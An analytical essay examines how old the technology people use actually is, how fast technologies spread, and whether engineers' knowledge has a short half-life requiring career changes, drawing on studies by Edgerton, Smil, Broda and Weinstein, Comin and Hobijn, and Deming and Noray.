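The most direct way to test the claim that most of today's technology is recent is to take things people use now and work out how old they are. A list of inventions gives a poor picture of what people use, because major technologies can take decades to spread, as the electric motor did.

Anyone who measures the age of the technology in use has to decide what counts as one technology, which date to use and how much weight to give each item. People who repeat the claim that most of today's technology is recent rarely make these decisions, which can change recent technology's share from a small minority to a large majority.

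### What counts as one technology, and when it began

Technology looks older when it is grouped into broader categories. The historian Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, asks why economists put the steam engine on their short lists of world-changing inventions instead of the heat engine, which would include petrol and diesel engines and gas turbines. Electricity raises the same problem, because if it covers radio, telephones and television, it's hard to say where it ends and information technology begins.

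*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) gives invention dates for 31 major technologies, from the mechanical spindle to mobile networks. The median date is 1910. Only two, the 3G and 4G networks, come from the last 30 years, and neither would count as recent if the list grouped them with the mobile phone, which it dates to 1973. The list also leans towards old technology, because Fink and colleagues chose technologies that had already spread widely.

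A technology's age also depends on which event is used to date it. The chemical company DuPont invented Teflon in 1938 and first sold it in 1945, and the first Teflon frying pans went on sale in 1956. As Edgerton notes, electric cars briefly outnumbered petrol cars in the United States in the early twentieth century, and about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis were electric between 1907 and 1918. Fink and colleagues, however, date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973.

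Dating a technology from its first sale is a reasonable compromise, since that date is easier to establish than the date of the first idea. In a 1913 contest on the ten greatest inventions of the previous 25 years, *Scientific American* dated each invention from its "commercial introduction", according to the magazine's *What Are the 10 Greatest Inventions of Our Time?* (2013).

### Fifteen things in a house and workshop

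The date a product was first sold is a poor guide to the age of the technology in use if the product has changed a great deal since. For each item, the table therefore gives approximate dates for both when people could first buy something of the kind and when the version now in common use appeared.

| Item | First sold | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Prehistory | Stainless steel, 1914 |
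| Brown Betty teapot | 17th century | 17th century |
| Vaccine | 1796 (first used) | mRNA vaccine, 2020 |
| Portland cement | 1820s | Limestone blend, 2012 |
| Mass-produced steel | 1850s | Standard American beam steel, 1998 |
| Light bulb | 1880 | LED bulb, about 2009 |
| Electric motor | 1880s | Brushless motor in a cordless drill, about 2010 |
| Paper clip | 1890s | 1890s |
| Aspirin | 1899 | Tablet, early 1900s |
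| Refrigerator | 1913 | Isobutane coolant, 1993 |
| Non-stick pan | 1956 | Coating made without the chemical PFOA, by 2015 |
| Laser | 1961 | Blue laser in a disc player, 2003 |
| Smartphone | 1994 | 2020s |
| Wi-Fi | 1999 | 2020s |
| Language model | 2020 | 2026 |

Of the fifteen items in the house, two (13 percent), Wi-Fi and the language model, were first sold in the last 30 years. The current versions of ten (67 percent) date from that period. If the recency formula applied, the first percentage would imply that technology doubles every 145 years, and the second that it doubles every 19.

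The shares also depend on how each item is dated. The first smartphone was IBM's Simon, which went on sale in 1994 and sold poorly. Dating the smartphone to the iPhone in 2007 instead raises the share from 13 to 20 percent. The fifteen items are also an illustration, not a random sample, and a house with more electronics would give higher shares.

Even a single object can be hard to date. The historian of science Steven Shapin describes his kitchen as a mixture of periods. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, he points out that nobody has significantly improved on the teapot since the seventeenth century, and that the keyboard layout of his laptop dates from a patent of 1878.

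Both columns are too crude for something like steel, because today's steel is neither a nineteenth-century product nor an invention of 1998. One could instead ask how much of a technology's present performance engineers have added in the last 30 years. *Moore's Curse*, by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum, reports that American corn yields have risen 2 percent a year since 1950, and that most of the basic technologies of energy, materials and transport improve by 1.5 to 3 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, 45 percent of today's performance comes from the last 30 years. At 1.5 to 3 percent, the share is 36 to 59 percent. The share is close to zero for the cruising speed of airliners, because the Boeing 787 flies only a few percent faster than the 707 did in 1958.

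All these shares weight each item equally, so a paper clip counts as much as a vaccine. If items were weighted by hours of attention, the smartphone would count for more than most of the others combined. Weighting by hours of service would favour cement, steel and the refrigerator, which are in use all day.

Importance is the weight most people probably have in mind, and it's the hardest to measure. Edgerton recommends measuring it by comparing a technology with the best alternative. People use paper clips everywhere, but they could staple their papers with little loss. The economic historian Robert Fogel made this kind of comparison for American railways by asking what canals and wagons could have carried instead. He found railways added less than 5 percent to output in 1890, so without them the economy would have reached the same size a year or two later. Edgerton notes that nobody has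 assessed the car, the aeroplane or electrification in such detail, so no one can weight even this short list by importance.

### Old technology at its peak

Edgerton argues that historians usually describe a technology around the time of its invention, although its use typically peaks decades later. The world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950 or 1900. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. When NASA tested its X-43A hypersonic aircraft in 2004, a B-52 bomber built in the 1950s carried it aloft.

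The best example is the horse, which a timeline based on inventions would place thousands of years before its use peaked. In *Creole technologies and global histories*, Edgerton reports that horse transport in Britain peaked in the early twentieth century, because railways brought more goods into cities and horses delivered them. In 1924 the country's largest railway company had as many horses as locomotives, about 10,000 of each. The number of horses on American farms peaked at more than 21 million in 1915, and the German army had 1.2 million horses at the beginning of 1945.

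This is good evidence that old technologies can grow alongside new ones, but weaker evidence about proportions, because Edgerton gives cases rather than a count. A 2007 review of the book in American Scientist complains that he chose many of his examples for vividness. In strategy+business' *Technology and Its Discontents*, Edgerton insists that there are "very, very many new things under the sun" and says he is criticizing exaggerated talk about change.

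Measuring use also has a bias, because if use peaks decades after invention, any survey will understate the importance of the technologies that will matter most. For example, a count of vehicles in 1900 would have made the car look trivial.

Smil (2005), in *Creating the Twentieth Century*, looks for the origins of technologies that later became essential and places them between 1867 and 1914. The 1880s alone brought power stations, steam turbines, cars, cheap aluminium, air-filled tyres and prestressed concrete. Aeroplanes, tractors, plastics and the assembly line followed after 1900. In Smil's view, most later growth came from refining these inventions and using them more.

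He supports this with a comparison, quoted in a review in American Scientist (2007). The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who died in 1794, would have found the world of 1910 full of "inexplicable wonders", but Edison, brought from the 1900s to 2005, would have understood most of the machines he saw.

Smil's dates fit the first-sale column of the table, where five of the fifteen items fall between 1867 and 1914. But an invention from 1880 has had more than a century to become a foundation for other things, while one from 2010 has had only sixteen years. So Smil can show that his chosen half-century was extraordinarily productive, but he can't yet compare it fairly with the present one.

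### New products of familiar kinds

*Product Creation and Destruction* (Broda and Weinstein, 2010) counts products using data from about 55,000 American households that scanned the bar code of everything they bought. The data cover groceries, drugstore goods and general merchandise, which make up about 40 percent of consumer spending on goods. Makers normally need a new bar code when they change a product in a way buyers would notice, so each code represents roughly one version of a product.

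| What counts as new in 2003 | Share of spending, new since 1999 | Share of spending, new since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The individual product (bar code) | 37% | 64% |
| The brand within its product type | 12% | 30% |
| The manufacturer | 7% | 18% |

For individual products, the claim that most of today's technology is recent is true and even understated. Both figures in the first row imply that about half of spending went to products less than six years old. These products also differed from older ones in more than trivial ways. Where Broda and Weinstein had details of size and flavour, new sizes and flavours together made up only about an eighth of spending on new products.

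But the number of product types, such as multivitamins or frozen pizza, barely changed, from 1,097 in 1994 to 1,093 in 2003. People were buying new things of the same kinds. The flat total could partly reflect how the market-research firm drew its categories, a problem the patent classes share. Still, the categories plausibly separate fast-changing goods from slow-changing ones. In a single year, products new to the market took 44 percent of spending on cameras and 1 percent on granulated sugar.

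The shopping data also show that most products on sale can be recent even when the total number isn't growing fast. Between 1994 and 2003 the number of different products rose by about 31 percent, and part of that rise probably came from a larger sample of households. Yet 78 percent of the products on sale in 2003 were new since 1994, and most of those had replaced older products. Applying the recency formula to these figures would count replacement as growth.

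Broda and Weinstein also estimated that consumers would have paid about 7 percent of their income to choose from the products of 2003 instead of those of 1994. That is a substantial gain for nine years, and statisticians miss much of it. But it is far smaller than the 64 percent of spending that went to new products, because most of the new products did much the same job as the old ones.

### Toffler's 800th lifetime

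Toffler dated the overwhelming majority of everyday goods to the 62 years before 1970. The shopping data make this plausible. If half of spending goes to products under six years old, almost none goes to products older than 62. Butter and sugar change more slowly than average, but the conclusion would still hold for most packaged goods.

The claim looks much weaker if a "good" means a kind of thing. Twelve of the fifteen items in the household table were on sale by 1970, and only a quarter of those, the refrigerator, the non-stick pan and the laser, first appeared after 1908. Dating each item by the version people used in 1970 adds at least the stainless steel knife, the polio vaccine, the tungsten light bulb and steel made by blowing oxygen through molten iron. That raises the share to 58 percent, which is a majority but not an overwhelming one.

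Toffler's claim is true of particular products but false of kinds of products. He needed it to be true of kinds, because he was arguing that change had become too fast for people to cope with, and replacing one detergent with another is not much of a shock. The claim about particular products also doesn't show that change is accelerating, since steady replacement would make nearly all products younger than a lifetime in any period.

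Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020) points out that Toffler conceded there was "no absolute way to measure change" and then relied on agreement among scholars that change was speeding up. The essay calls this circular. The criticism is fair, although Toffler did give figures for particular trends such as energy use and travel speed.

### The sleeper from 1950

The physicist Tom Murphy makes the sceptic's case in *You Call this Progress?* (Do the Math, 2015). He imagines one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aeroplanes, radio, television, radar and atomic bombs. The second would understand nearly everything in a modern house. A mobile phone would seem like a telephone without a cord and a computer like an interactive television, and only satellite navigation might look like magic.

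Murphy claims, in what he calls a slight overstatement, that no major invention appeared in his first 45 years. He grants that the internet transformed life, but he counts it as a refinement because computers already communicated over local networks before he was born. He also argues that solar, wind, nuclear fission, biofuels and fuel cells had all been demonstrated by 1970, and that decades of research since then had added no new energy source.

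The best reply is that Murphy uses two standards. His 1885 sleeper is amazed by what had come into common use by 1950, but Murphy judges his own lifetime by what already existed somewhere in 1970. If satellite navigation is a refinement of older radio beacons, then radio is a refinement of the telegraph, and an electric cooker is a refinement of a stove. Applying this strict standard to both periods removes items from each list. Aeroplanes and nuclear fission would still count as new, so the earlier period might still have more new technology, but by a smaller margin.

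The choice of middle date also matters. Moving Murphy's three dates back by five years would put the atomic bomb, the transistor and the microwave oven in the later period, because all three appeared after the start of 1945. Murphy mentions medicine but admits that he lacks expertise in it. The first MRI scan of a person, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation and the first genetically engineered drug all came between 1970 and 1985.

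AI has further weakened Murphy's argument since 2015. One reader who commented on the essay thought that even a chimpanzee's level of intelligence was several generations of technology away. Language models now write software and solve open problems in mathematics. Someone who fell asleep in 1950 and woke today would have no household object to compare them with, although specialists might have been less surprised, since Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence that year. Murphy could still call a language model a refined computer, but by that standard almost nothing built on a computer could count as new.

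Murphy's comparison is most convincing for physical surroundings. Streets, kitchens and bathrooms changed more between 1885 and 1950 than they have since, which agrees with Gordon's finding that productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century. The sleeper test exaggerates the difference, though, because it measures how strange things look, and software can change how people work and talk to each other without changing the look of a room.

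### Does new technology spread faster?

Toffler also argued that inventions were reaching users more quickly. Economists study this with the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

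Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years between invention and arrival. The lag was 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. In their overall trend, the lag for a technology invented a century later is about a third as long.

The fall is probably real but smaller than these numbers suggest. The 4G figures end in 2023, only 14 years after its launch in 2009, so no country's recorded lag could be longer than that. The mechanical spindle dates from 1779, so its lags could exceed 170 years. 4G could also use existing towers and customers. Some recent technologies have spread slowly. Solar power, whose silicon cells date from 1954, has an average lag of 56 years. The reported lag for electric cars is 37 years, but it would be far longer if counted from the first ones sold.

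A technology's arrival is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about half as intensively as advanced economies do. They found that this gap had closed for mobile networks but widened for older technologies. An earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries were converging, three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. The two studies measure use differently, so the evidence on arrival is firmer than the evidence on intensity of use.

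Popular charts of the years each technology took to reach 50 million users greatly exaggerate how much adoption has sped up. A common version gives 38 years for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet, but the starting dates aren't comparable. The radio figure makes sense only if the count begins with experiments in the 1890s, while the internet's count begins when it opened to the public in the 1990s. The internet took about 27 years if counted from 1969, when the first link of its predecessor, the ARPANET, was made.

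Reaching fifty million people also meant reaching more than 2 percent of the world's population in the mid-1930s, but it now means reaching about 0.6 percent. A free app spreads more easily than a device people have to buy, because they can install it on a phone they already own.

Comparing shares of households is fairer. According to the think tank ITIF, radio went from 10 percent of American homes in 1925 to 68 percent a decade later, and television reached half of them within eight years of its commercial launch. People were much poorer then, which makes these speeds more impressive. The charts also leave out recent products that spread slowly. Home robots went on sale in 2002 and consumer 3D printers in 2010, and neither came close to reaching half of American homes within a decade.

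Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, by a similar measure. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched, and found that about 40 percent had used generative AI. A year later, the share of those surveyed was about 55 percent. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and the personal computer had reached about 20 percent three years after IBM launched its model in 1981.

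This difference is real, but it owes much to the earlier technologies. The cheapest version of the IBM personal computer cost $1,565, more than $5,000 in today's money, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with a browser. The comparison also counts people who used AI only occasionally. In 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted with only a few percent of all working hours.

Faster adoption can make the technology in use younger even if the rate of invention stays the same. Suppose inventors have produced one major technology a year for 200 years, and each takes 45 years to reach users. Then nothing invented in the last 30 years is in use. If the lag falls to 15 years, 185 technologies are in use, and 15 of them (8 percent) were invented in the last 30 years. With no lag, the share would be 15 percent, and it could rise further only if invention sped up or old technologies fell out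 of use.

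## Whether engineers see several new fields in a career

People can take up a new technology without changing their line of work. Engineers are more exposed, because a new device may replace the very thing they know how to design. Hamming's case for the career claim has four steps:

1. Knowledge grows fast, doubling about every 17 years.
2. The growth creates new fields and makes old knowledge obsolete, so that half of what a technical student learns is out of date within 15 years.
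3. A career lasts about forty years, which is long compared with either figure.
4. Engineers therefore have to learn new fields several times or fall behind.

With a half-life of 15 years, only about 16 percent of what an engineer learned at college would still be current after forty years.

### From growing knowledge to changing careers

Knowledge does not become obsolete just because more is added to it. Mathematicians have added theorems for more than two thousand years, and the old ones still hold. If knowledge grows fivefold during a career and nothing goes out of use, an engineer ends up knowing a much smaller share of the total but can still use everything they learned at college. Knowledge becomes obsolete when something replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and even then only part of it is lost. Hamming pointed out that feedback theory and the formulas for amplifier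 gain outlived the tubes that engineers had first used them for.

New fields don't require anyone to change jobs either. Suppose there are 1,000 engineers who work for forty years, so 25 retire every year and 25 graduates replace them. If new fields create 10 jobs a year, graduates can fill them all. After forty years, 400 of the 1,000 engineers work in fields that did not exist at the start, and no one has changed fields. Established engineers have to move only if new fields create more than 25 jobs a year, and the limit is higher if the profession is growing.

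Hamming's own stories fit this picture, perhaps better than he noticed. He and three colleagues of about the same age arrived at Bell Labs around 1946 and became known as the Four Young Turks. His boss, Hendrik Bode, had made his name analysing electrical networks with complex variables, and disliked Hamming's reliance on computing machines. Hamming told the story to warn students that the methods behind their success would not suit the next generation. It also shows new people bringing in a new method while an older engineer stayed in his own field, and engineering students still learn to draw Bode plots.

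The word "sees" also makes the claim too easy to defend. By Hamming's figures, about 25,000 new specialties would appear during a career, and an engineer might work in none of them. The claim is interesting only if it means that engineers have to learn and work in several new fields.

Besides learning to learn, Hamming advised students to concentrate on fundamentals. He said a fundamental has been around for a long time and the rest of the field can be derived from it, though he admitted these two tests were inadequate. Vacuum tubes, about forty years old when he started studying them at Bell Labs, would have passed the first test but failed the second, because nobody could derive electronics from the behaviour of a tube.

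It's hard to say whether continuing education makes engineers more adaptable. In *The Relevance of Career-Long Education*, Atkinson noted that people concerned about the engineering workforce believed it did, but that no research supported this.

### Where the half-life figures come from

Hamming's 15 years is one of several figures for the half-life of an engineer's knowledge. The term comes from radioactivity, where it means the time half of a sample takes to decay. Burton and Kebler (1960), in *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures*, applied the analogy to published research and suggested it could help librarians plan their collections.

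For publications, half-life usually means the median age of the works that authors cite, and growth in the literature is enough to produce a half-life. The scientific literature has doubled about every 14 years since 1952. If authors cited every existing paper equally often, half of their citations would go to papers less than 14 years old, even though no paper had lost value.

By 1963 people were applying the term "half-life" to engineers as well as to papers. Time magazine reported that, by one estimate, new engineering graduates could expect a professional half-life of about ten years. Electronics had gone from the vacuum tube to the laser in 15 years. Time also reported that only half of what the graduates would need to know was available yet. That claim is about the growth of knowledge, and it could be true even if nothing they had learned became obsolete.

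In *The Dollars and Sense of Continuing Education* (1966), the electrical engineer Thomas Jones put the half-life at "not more than ten years". He credited unnamed experts and gave no method. Jones was president of the University of South Carolina, and he spent much of the article urging readers to take graduate degrees. A 1967 paper for UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development organisation, repeated the ten-year figure in nearly the same words as *Time*.

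Jones used a ten-year half-life to work out a study plan. An engineering degree took 4,800 hours of work, so an engineer would lose 2,400 hours' worth of knowledge in ten years, or 240 a year. Studying for five hours a week, with four weeks off each year, would replace it. This calculation assumes a steady loss, but with a true half-life the loss is fastest at the start, at about 330 hours a year. An engineer who followed the plan would see their knowledge shrink towards 3,460 hours' worth, or 72 percent of the original. Maintaining the original amount would take almost seven hours a week.

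In *On the Obsolescence of Scientists and Engineers* (1966), Ferdinand complained that educators had rushed to set up retraining programmes before anyone had established the size of the problem. In 1969 S. B. Zelikoff tried to measure it by comparing engineering schools' course catalogues from different years, treating the content of dropped courses as obsolete.

Zelikoff's method measures only what schools teach. A school may drop a course because it has merged it with another, or keep a course's title while changing its content completely. In a letter to the editor about Zelikoff's article, Robert Boynton (1969) summarised the result as a loss of about 10 percent a year in the early period after graduation, which would give a half-life of 6.6 years if the rate continued.

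Boynton's letter also shows little agreement on how much engineers should study to keep their knowledge current. Zelikoff recommended three weeks a year, Boynton thought 10 percent of an engineer's time was more reasonable, and an earlier proposal had called for 25 percent. Comparing people rather than courses would have been a better way to measure obsolescence. *Measuring the obsolescence of knowledge*, a chapter by the economist Sherwin Rosen, suggested testing individuals at different ages, but the engineering half-lives are not based on such tests.

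Later figures were shorter. Smerdon, writing after a National Academy of Engineering workshop on lifelong learning, cited a group of experts who put the half-life at 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers. Another popular pair of figures has the half-life of an engineering degree falling from 35 years in 1930 to 10 in 1960. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would now be under eight months, and most of what students learned would be useless by graduation even if they forgot none of it.

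### Testing the five-year half-life of software ideas

Rapid obsolescence should be easiest to find in software. Kruchten (2008), in *The Biological Half-Life of Software Engineering Ideas*, guessed that important ideas in the field had a half-life of five years, but said he had not rigorously tested this. He picked 50 items from 1988 issues of *IEEE Software* and judged that perhaps three still mattered. That fits his guess, since a five-year half-life would leave about three of the 50 after 20 years.

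The fit is good, but the sample favours short-lived items. Magazines cover news, and Kruchten's items included products such as the operating system OS/2 and companies that had bought advertisements. He thought some of what he had learned as a student, such as modularity, might still be important.

Kruchten's column also contains a second sample. A student had shown him a list of nine technologies taken from job advertisements, including C#, Python and HTML, and he replied that such techniques would soon vanish. With a five-year half-life, fewer than one of the nine would still matter in 2026. At least C#, Python and HTML still do, which suggests a half-life of 11 years or more. Nine items are far too few to settle anything, but technologies that employers already ask for by name probably last longer than those in the news.

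Datta, Sarkar and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering the Rise and Fall of Software Engineering Ideas*, tested the five-year guess on 19,731 research papers published between 1975 and 2010. A program sorted the papers into 80 topics based on the words in their titles and abstracts. The researchers measured how long each topic's share of all papers took to fall permanently from its peak to half that level. The average was 11.5 years, or 10.1 years when they used citations instead of papers. Between 25 and 35 of the 80 topics had not declined in this way. Two older measures, based on the age of cited papers, gave 7.6 and 5.6 years.

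Between 1976 and 2010, the average number of papers a year on each of the declining topics rose from 2.7 to 15.7. Their share of all papers fell because the number of papers on other topics increased faster. An engineer who had specialised in a declining topic would still have had more to read every year.

### What employers ask for

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) examined what employers want from engineers, using 22.7 million American online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They compared advertisements by the same employer for the same occupation in the same area. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent, or at most a twentieth as common, in 2007. They counted it as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common.

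In 2019, about 29 percent of job advertisements asked for at least one new skill. The share was 47 percent in computing and mathematical jobs and under 20 percent in education and law. Python and machine learning were among the fastest-growing skills, while Adobe Flash and analog design had declined. About a third of the change involved specific software.

In computing and engineering, about 41 percent of job advertisements listed a new skill, both for beginners and for people with 12 years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners to 24 percent for experienced workers. This is good evidence that engineers have to keep learning, but the new skills are usually tools or techniques, such as Python, and learning one is a much smaller change than entering a new field.

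The advertisements also suggest that old skills last far longer than the half-life figures imply. The table shows how much would have become obsolete over the same 12 years at those half-lives.

| Claimed half-life | Whose knowledge | Obsolete after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (Hamming) | Technical graduates | 43% |
| 10 years (Thomas Jones) | Engineers | 56% |
| 5 years (Kruchten) | Software ideas | 81% |
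| 2.5 years (Smerdon) | Software engineers | 96% |

In computing and mathematical jobs, 16 percent of the advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that had become obsolete by 2019. The average advertisement in the whole sample listed nine skills. If each of those 16 percent listed one obsolete skill among nine, less than 2 percent of the skills employers had asked for were obsolete.

The 2 percent figure underestimates obsolescence. A skill that became half as common doesn't count as old under this definition, general requirements such as communication never go out of date, and "Java" counts as the same skill in both years although the language has changed. But correcting for these problems seems unlikely to raise the figure to 81 percent.

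Deming and Noray also looked for acceleration in newspaper job advertisements from the 1970s to the 1990s. The rate of skill change in science and engineering jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, rose again later that decade and fell in the 1990s. The rate in other jobs barely changed. The newspaper and online data are too different to compare their levels of skill change, but the newspaper data look more like a burst around the arrival of the personal computer than a steady rise.

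### How obsolescence affects pay

Deming and Noray explain the effect of changing skills on pay with a small model. A worker's pay in year t of a career is

pay = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here H is what the worker learned at college, a is what they learn each year on the job, Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, and w is the wage per unit of skill. In the table, w = 1, H = 10 and a = 1.

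| Share of tasks new each year | Pay in year 1 | Year 11 | Year 21 | Year 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2% | 10 | 16.3 | 20.0 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| 6.7% (ten-year half-life) | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |

Graduates' pay actually rises strongly with age in every subject. A ten-year half-life could be right only if engineers learned much faster on the job than the table assumes.

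The evidence supports the model's milder prediction, that pay grows more slowly in fast-changing jobs. Early in their careers, Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45 percent more than a broad comparison group of graduates, and by age 50 they earned 33 percent more. Among graduates in other subjects who worked in computing or engineering, the advantage fell from 40 to 20 percent within a decade. The advantage grew with age for computing and engineering graduates in other occupations, so the decline comes from the jobs rather than the degrees.

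The surveys compared people of different ages and did not follow the same people through their careers. The 50-year-olds may have been taught differently from today's graduates, as well as longer ago. Deming and Noray found similar patterns in two other American surveys, one of which goes back to 1973, so such differences between generations are unlikely to explain the whole decline. The 33 percent advantage that remains at 50 also suggests that engineers' knowledge has not become worthless.

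### Leaving for management

The clearest change of field in these data is a move out of engineering. Among full-time workers with computing or engineering degrees, 59 percent had computing or engineering jobs at age 26, compared with 41 percent at age 50. Management jobs outside science and engineering accounted for most of the difference. Workers who scored higher on an aptitude test were more likely to start in science and engineering, but they also left faster. Deming and Noray argue that quick learners gain most in jobs where what they learn stays useful.

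Zelikoff found that many engineers wanted to study industrial management, and took this as a sign that they felt obsolete. In 1969 Boynton offered a simpler reason. Most companies gave engineers no way to advance within engineering that was comparable to management, and Boynton thought the engineers understood how their employers handed out pay and promotions. Both explanations could be true, and pay data alone can't separate them, because fading skills and better-paid management jobs would both make engineering look less attractive with age. Either way, an engineer who becomes a manager has changed occupation without entering a new field of technology.

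### Sixty percent of jobs

Some support for the claim that engineers see several new fields in a career comes from data on new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues collected the job titles that the US Census Bureau had added to its index of occupations since 1940 and linked them to census data on workers. They found that most people now work in job specialties introduced after 1940. A chart by the investment firm Apollo, *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024), gives the share as 60%.

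Many of the new job titles are specialties within older occupations, and each title is dated to when census officials listed it. Wind turbine technician is a new job, but sommelier also entered the index around 2010, long after restaurants began to employ wine waiters.

The 60 percent share of jobs in new specialties is also less dramatic because it built up over 78 years, from 1940 to 2018. By the recency formula, it implies a doubling time of 59 years, so about 37 percent of jobs would be in new specialties after a forty-year career. That doubling time corresponds to roughly 1.2 percent of jobs a year. If careers last forty years, retirement frees about 2.5 percent of jobs a year, so young workers could have filled all the new specialties while everyone else kept the specialty they had.

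This average covers the whole workforce, and engineers probably see more change. Autor and colleagues found that new work before 1980 appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and has since shifted towards highly paid professions and, to a lesser degree, low-paid services. Software also grew faster than replacing retirees with new workers could explain. But a fast-growing profession recruits many graduates, so the figures don't show how many experienced engineers moved into software.

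### The burden of knowledge

Growing knowledge can also keep people in one field. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, argues that inventors have to learn what is already known before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study longer, or learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest.

Jones found both responses among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, and the average team grew by about 17 percent a decade. The chance that an inventor switched technical areas between patents fell by about 6 percent a decade, which would make switching about a fifth less common over a forty-year career. This is nearly the opposite of the career claim, though both start from the premise that knowledge is growing.

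Physicists seem to have moved the other way. In *Increasing Trend of Scientists to Switch Between Topics* (2019), An Zeng and colleagues found that scientists now switch between topics more often than earlier generations did. They grouped each scientist's papers by shared references and treated each large group as a topic. Scientists who switched often early in their careers published less overall, while those who switched often later published more. At every stage, frequent switchers received fewer citations per paper.

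The two findings are compatible if people now switch between more closely related topics. A physicist who alternates between two problems in superconductivity counts as a frequent switcher in Zeng's analysis, but an inventor who did the same might never leave one patent category. Zeng and colleagues also included only scientists with long publication records, so their results describe people who stayed in research and did well at it.

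Papers and patents are less likely to be highly cited when they are further from their authors' earlier work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), by Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and four colleagues, estimated that distance for millions of papers and patents by comparing the sources each drew on with those used in the earlier work. About 7 percent of the papers closest to the researchers' earlier work ranked among the most-cited 5 percent, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it. For patents, the share fell from about 8 to about 4 percent.

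The penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020 in response to a sudden outside event, which makes it less likely that the penalty arises only because struggling researchers are the ones who move.

The pivot penalty applies to people working at the frontier of research, who have to know a new field well enough to extend it. As knowledge grows, they have more fields to move into, but moving becomes harder. Most engineers are not trying to write a highly cited paper. Someone who leaves car engines for battery packs can use methods that battery engineers worked out years ago, and may do very well.

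### AI and software careers

Software engineers now face the fastest change. Deming and Noray report that the share of science and engineering job advertisements asking for machine learning or AI rose from 3.9 percent in 2007 to 20.4 percent in 2019. At that time only a few programmers built AI, and most programmers now use it.

Young workers gained in earlier bursts of technological change. After allowing for the usual effect of age on pay, science and engineering workers aged 23 to 26 earned almost no premium over older colleagues in the mid-1970s, but they earned a premium of 18 to 24 percent during the 1980s because they arrived with the new skills.

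With AI, young software developers seem to be losing out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from payroll records that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. They suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses more easily than what they learn from practice.

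Other causes contributed, including technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or working hours through 2024 in 11 occupations, including software development. The American decline among young developers is large, but it is uncertain how much of it AI caused.

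Students have reacted anyway. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, nearly twice the previous year's drop, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell 18 percent and graduate enrolment fell 27 percent, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly this autumn.

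Enrolment reflects students' expectations, which have been wrong before. Students who avoided computer science in 2004, for example, missed a long boom. The number of American computer science degrees fell by more than a third after the mid-1980s and again after the dot-com crash, and both times it later reached new highs.

If fewer young people enter software this time, though, the claim that engineers see several new fields in a career becomes more plausible. Graduates have been the easiest people to put into new fields, and with fewer of them, companies will have to move experienced engineers into new kinds of work. AI may also make moving easier, since an engineer can ask a model to explain an unfamiliar field or write code in an unfamiliar language. But an engineer who can't judge the answers still has much of the field left to learn.

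### Which engineers the claim fits

The claim fits software engineers best. Deming and Noray's index of skill change is 4.8 for computing occupations, compared with 3.8 for engineers, 3.0 for the average occupation and 1.6 for schoolteachers. Someone who started programming in 1986 and retires in 2026 may have worked on mainframes, personal computers, websites, phone apps, cloud services and AI. These could count as six fields or as one field with six sets of tools. Much of the underlying knowledge, such as how to divide a large program into parts, applied to all six.

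The claim that engineers see several new fields in a career fits electronics engineers who started in the late 1940s well, since they went from tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. It also fits people who serve many departments, as Hamming did. It fits engineers who work on mature technology less well. A structural engineer still calculates the bending of a beam with an eighteenth-century theory, although a computer does the arithmetic and the building codes change every few years. It fits research specialists least, because they have the most to lose by changing fields.

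Deming and Noray's data suggest that a typical engineering graduate changes direction once or twice, often at the very start. Only 42 percent of engineering graduates aged 23 to 26 worked as engineers, and another 13 percent in computing. A new graduate can therefore expect to learn new tools throughout a career and has a fair chance of ending up in management. Engineers in software and electronics could realistically work in several new fields, but most engineers don't need to plan for it.

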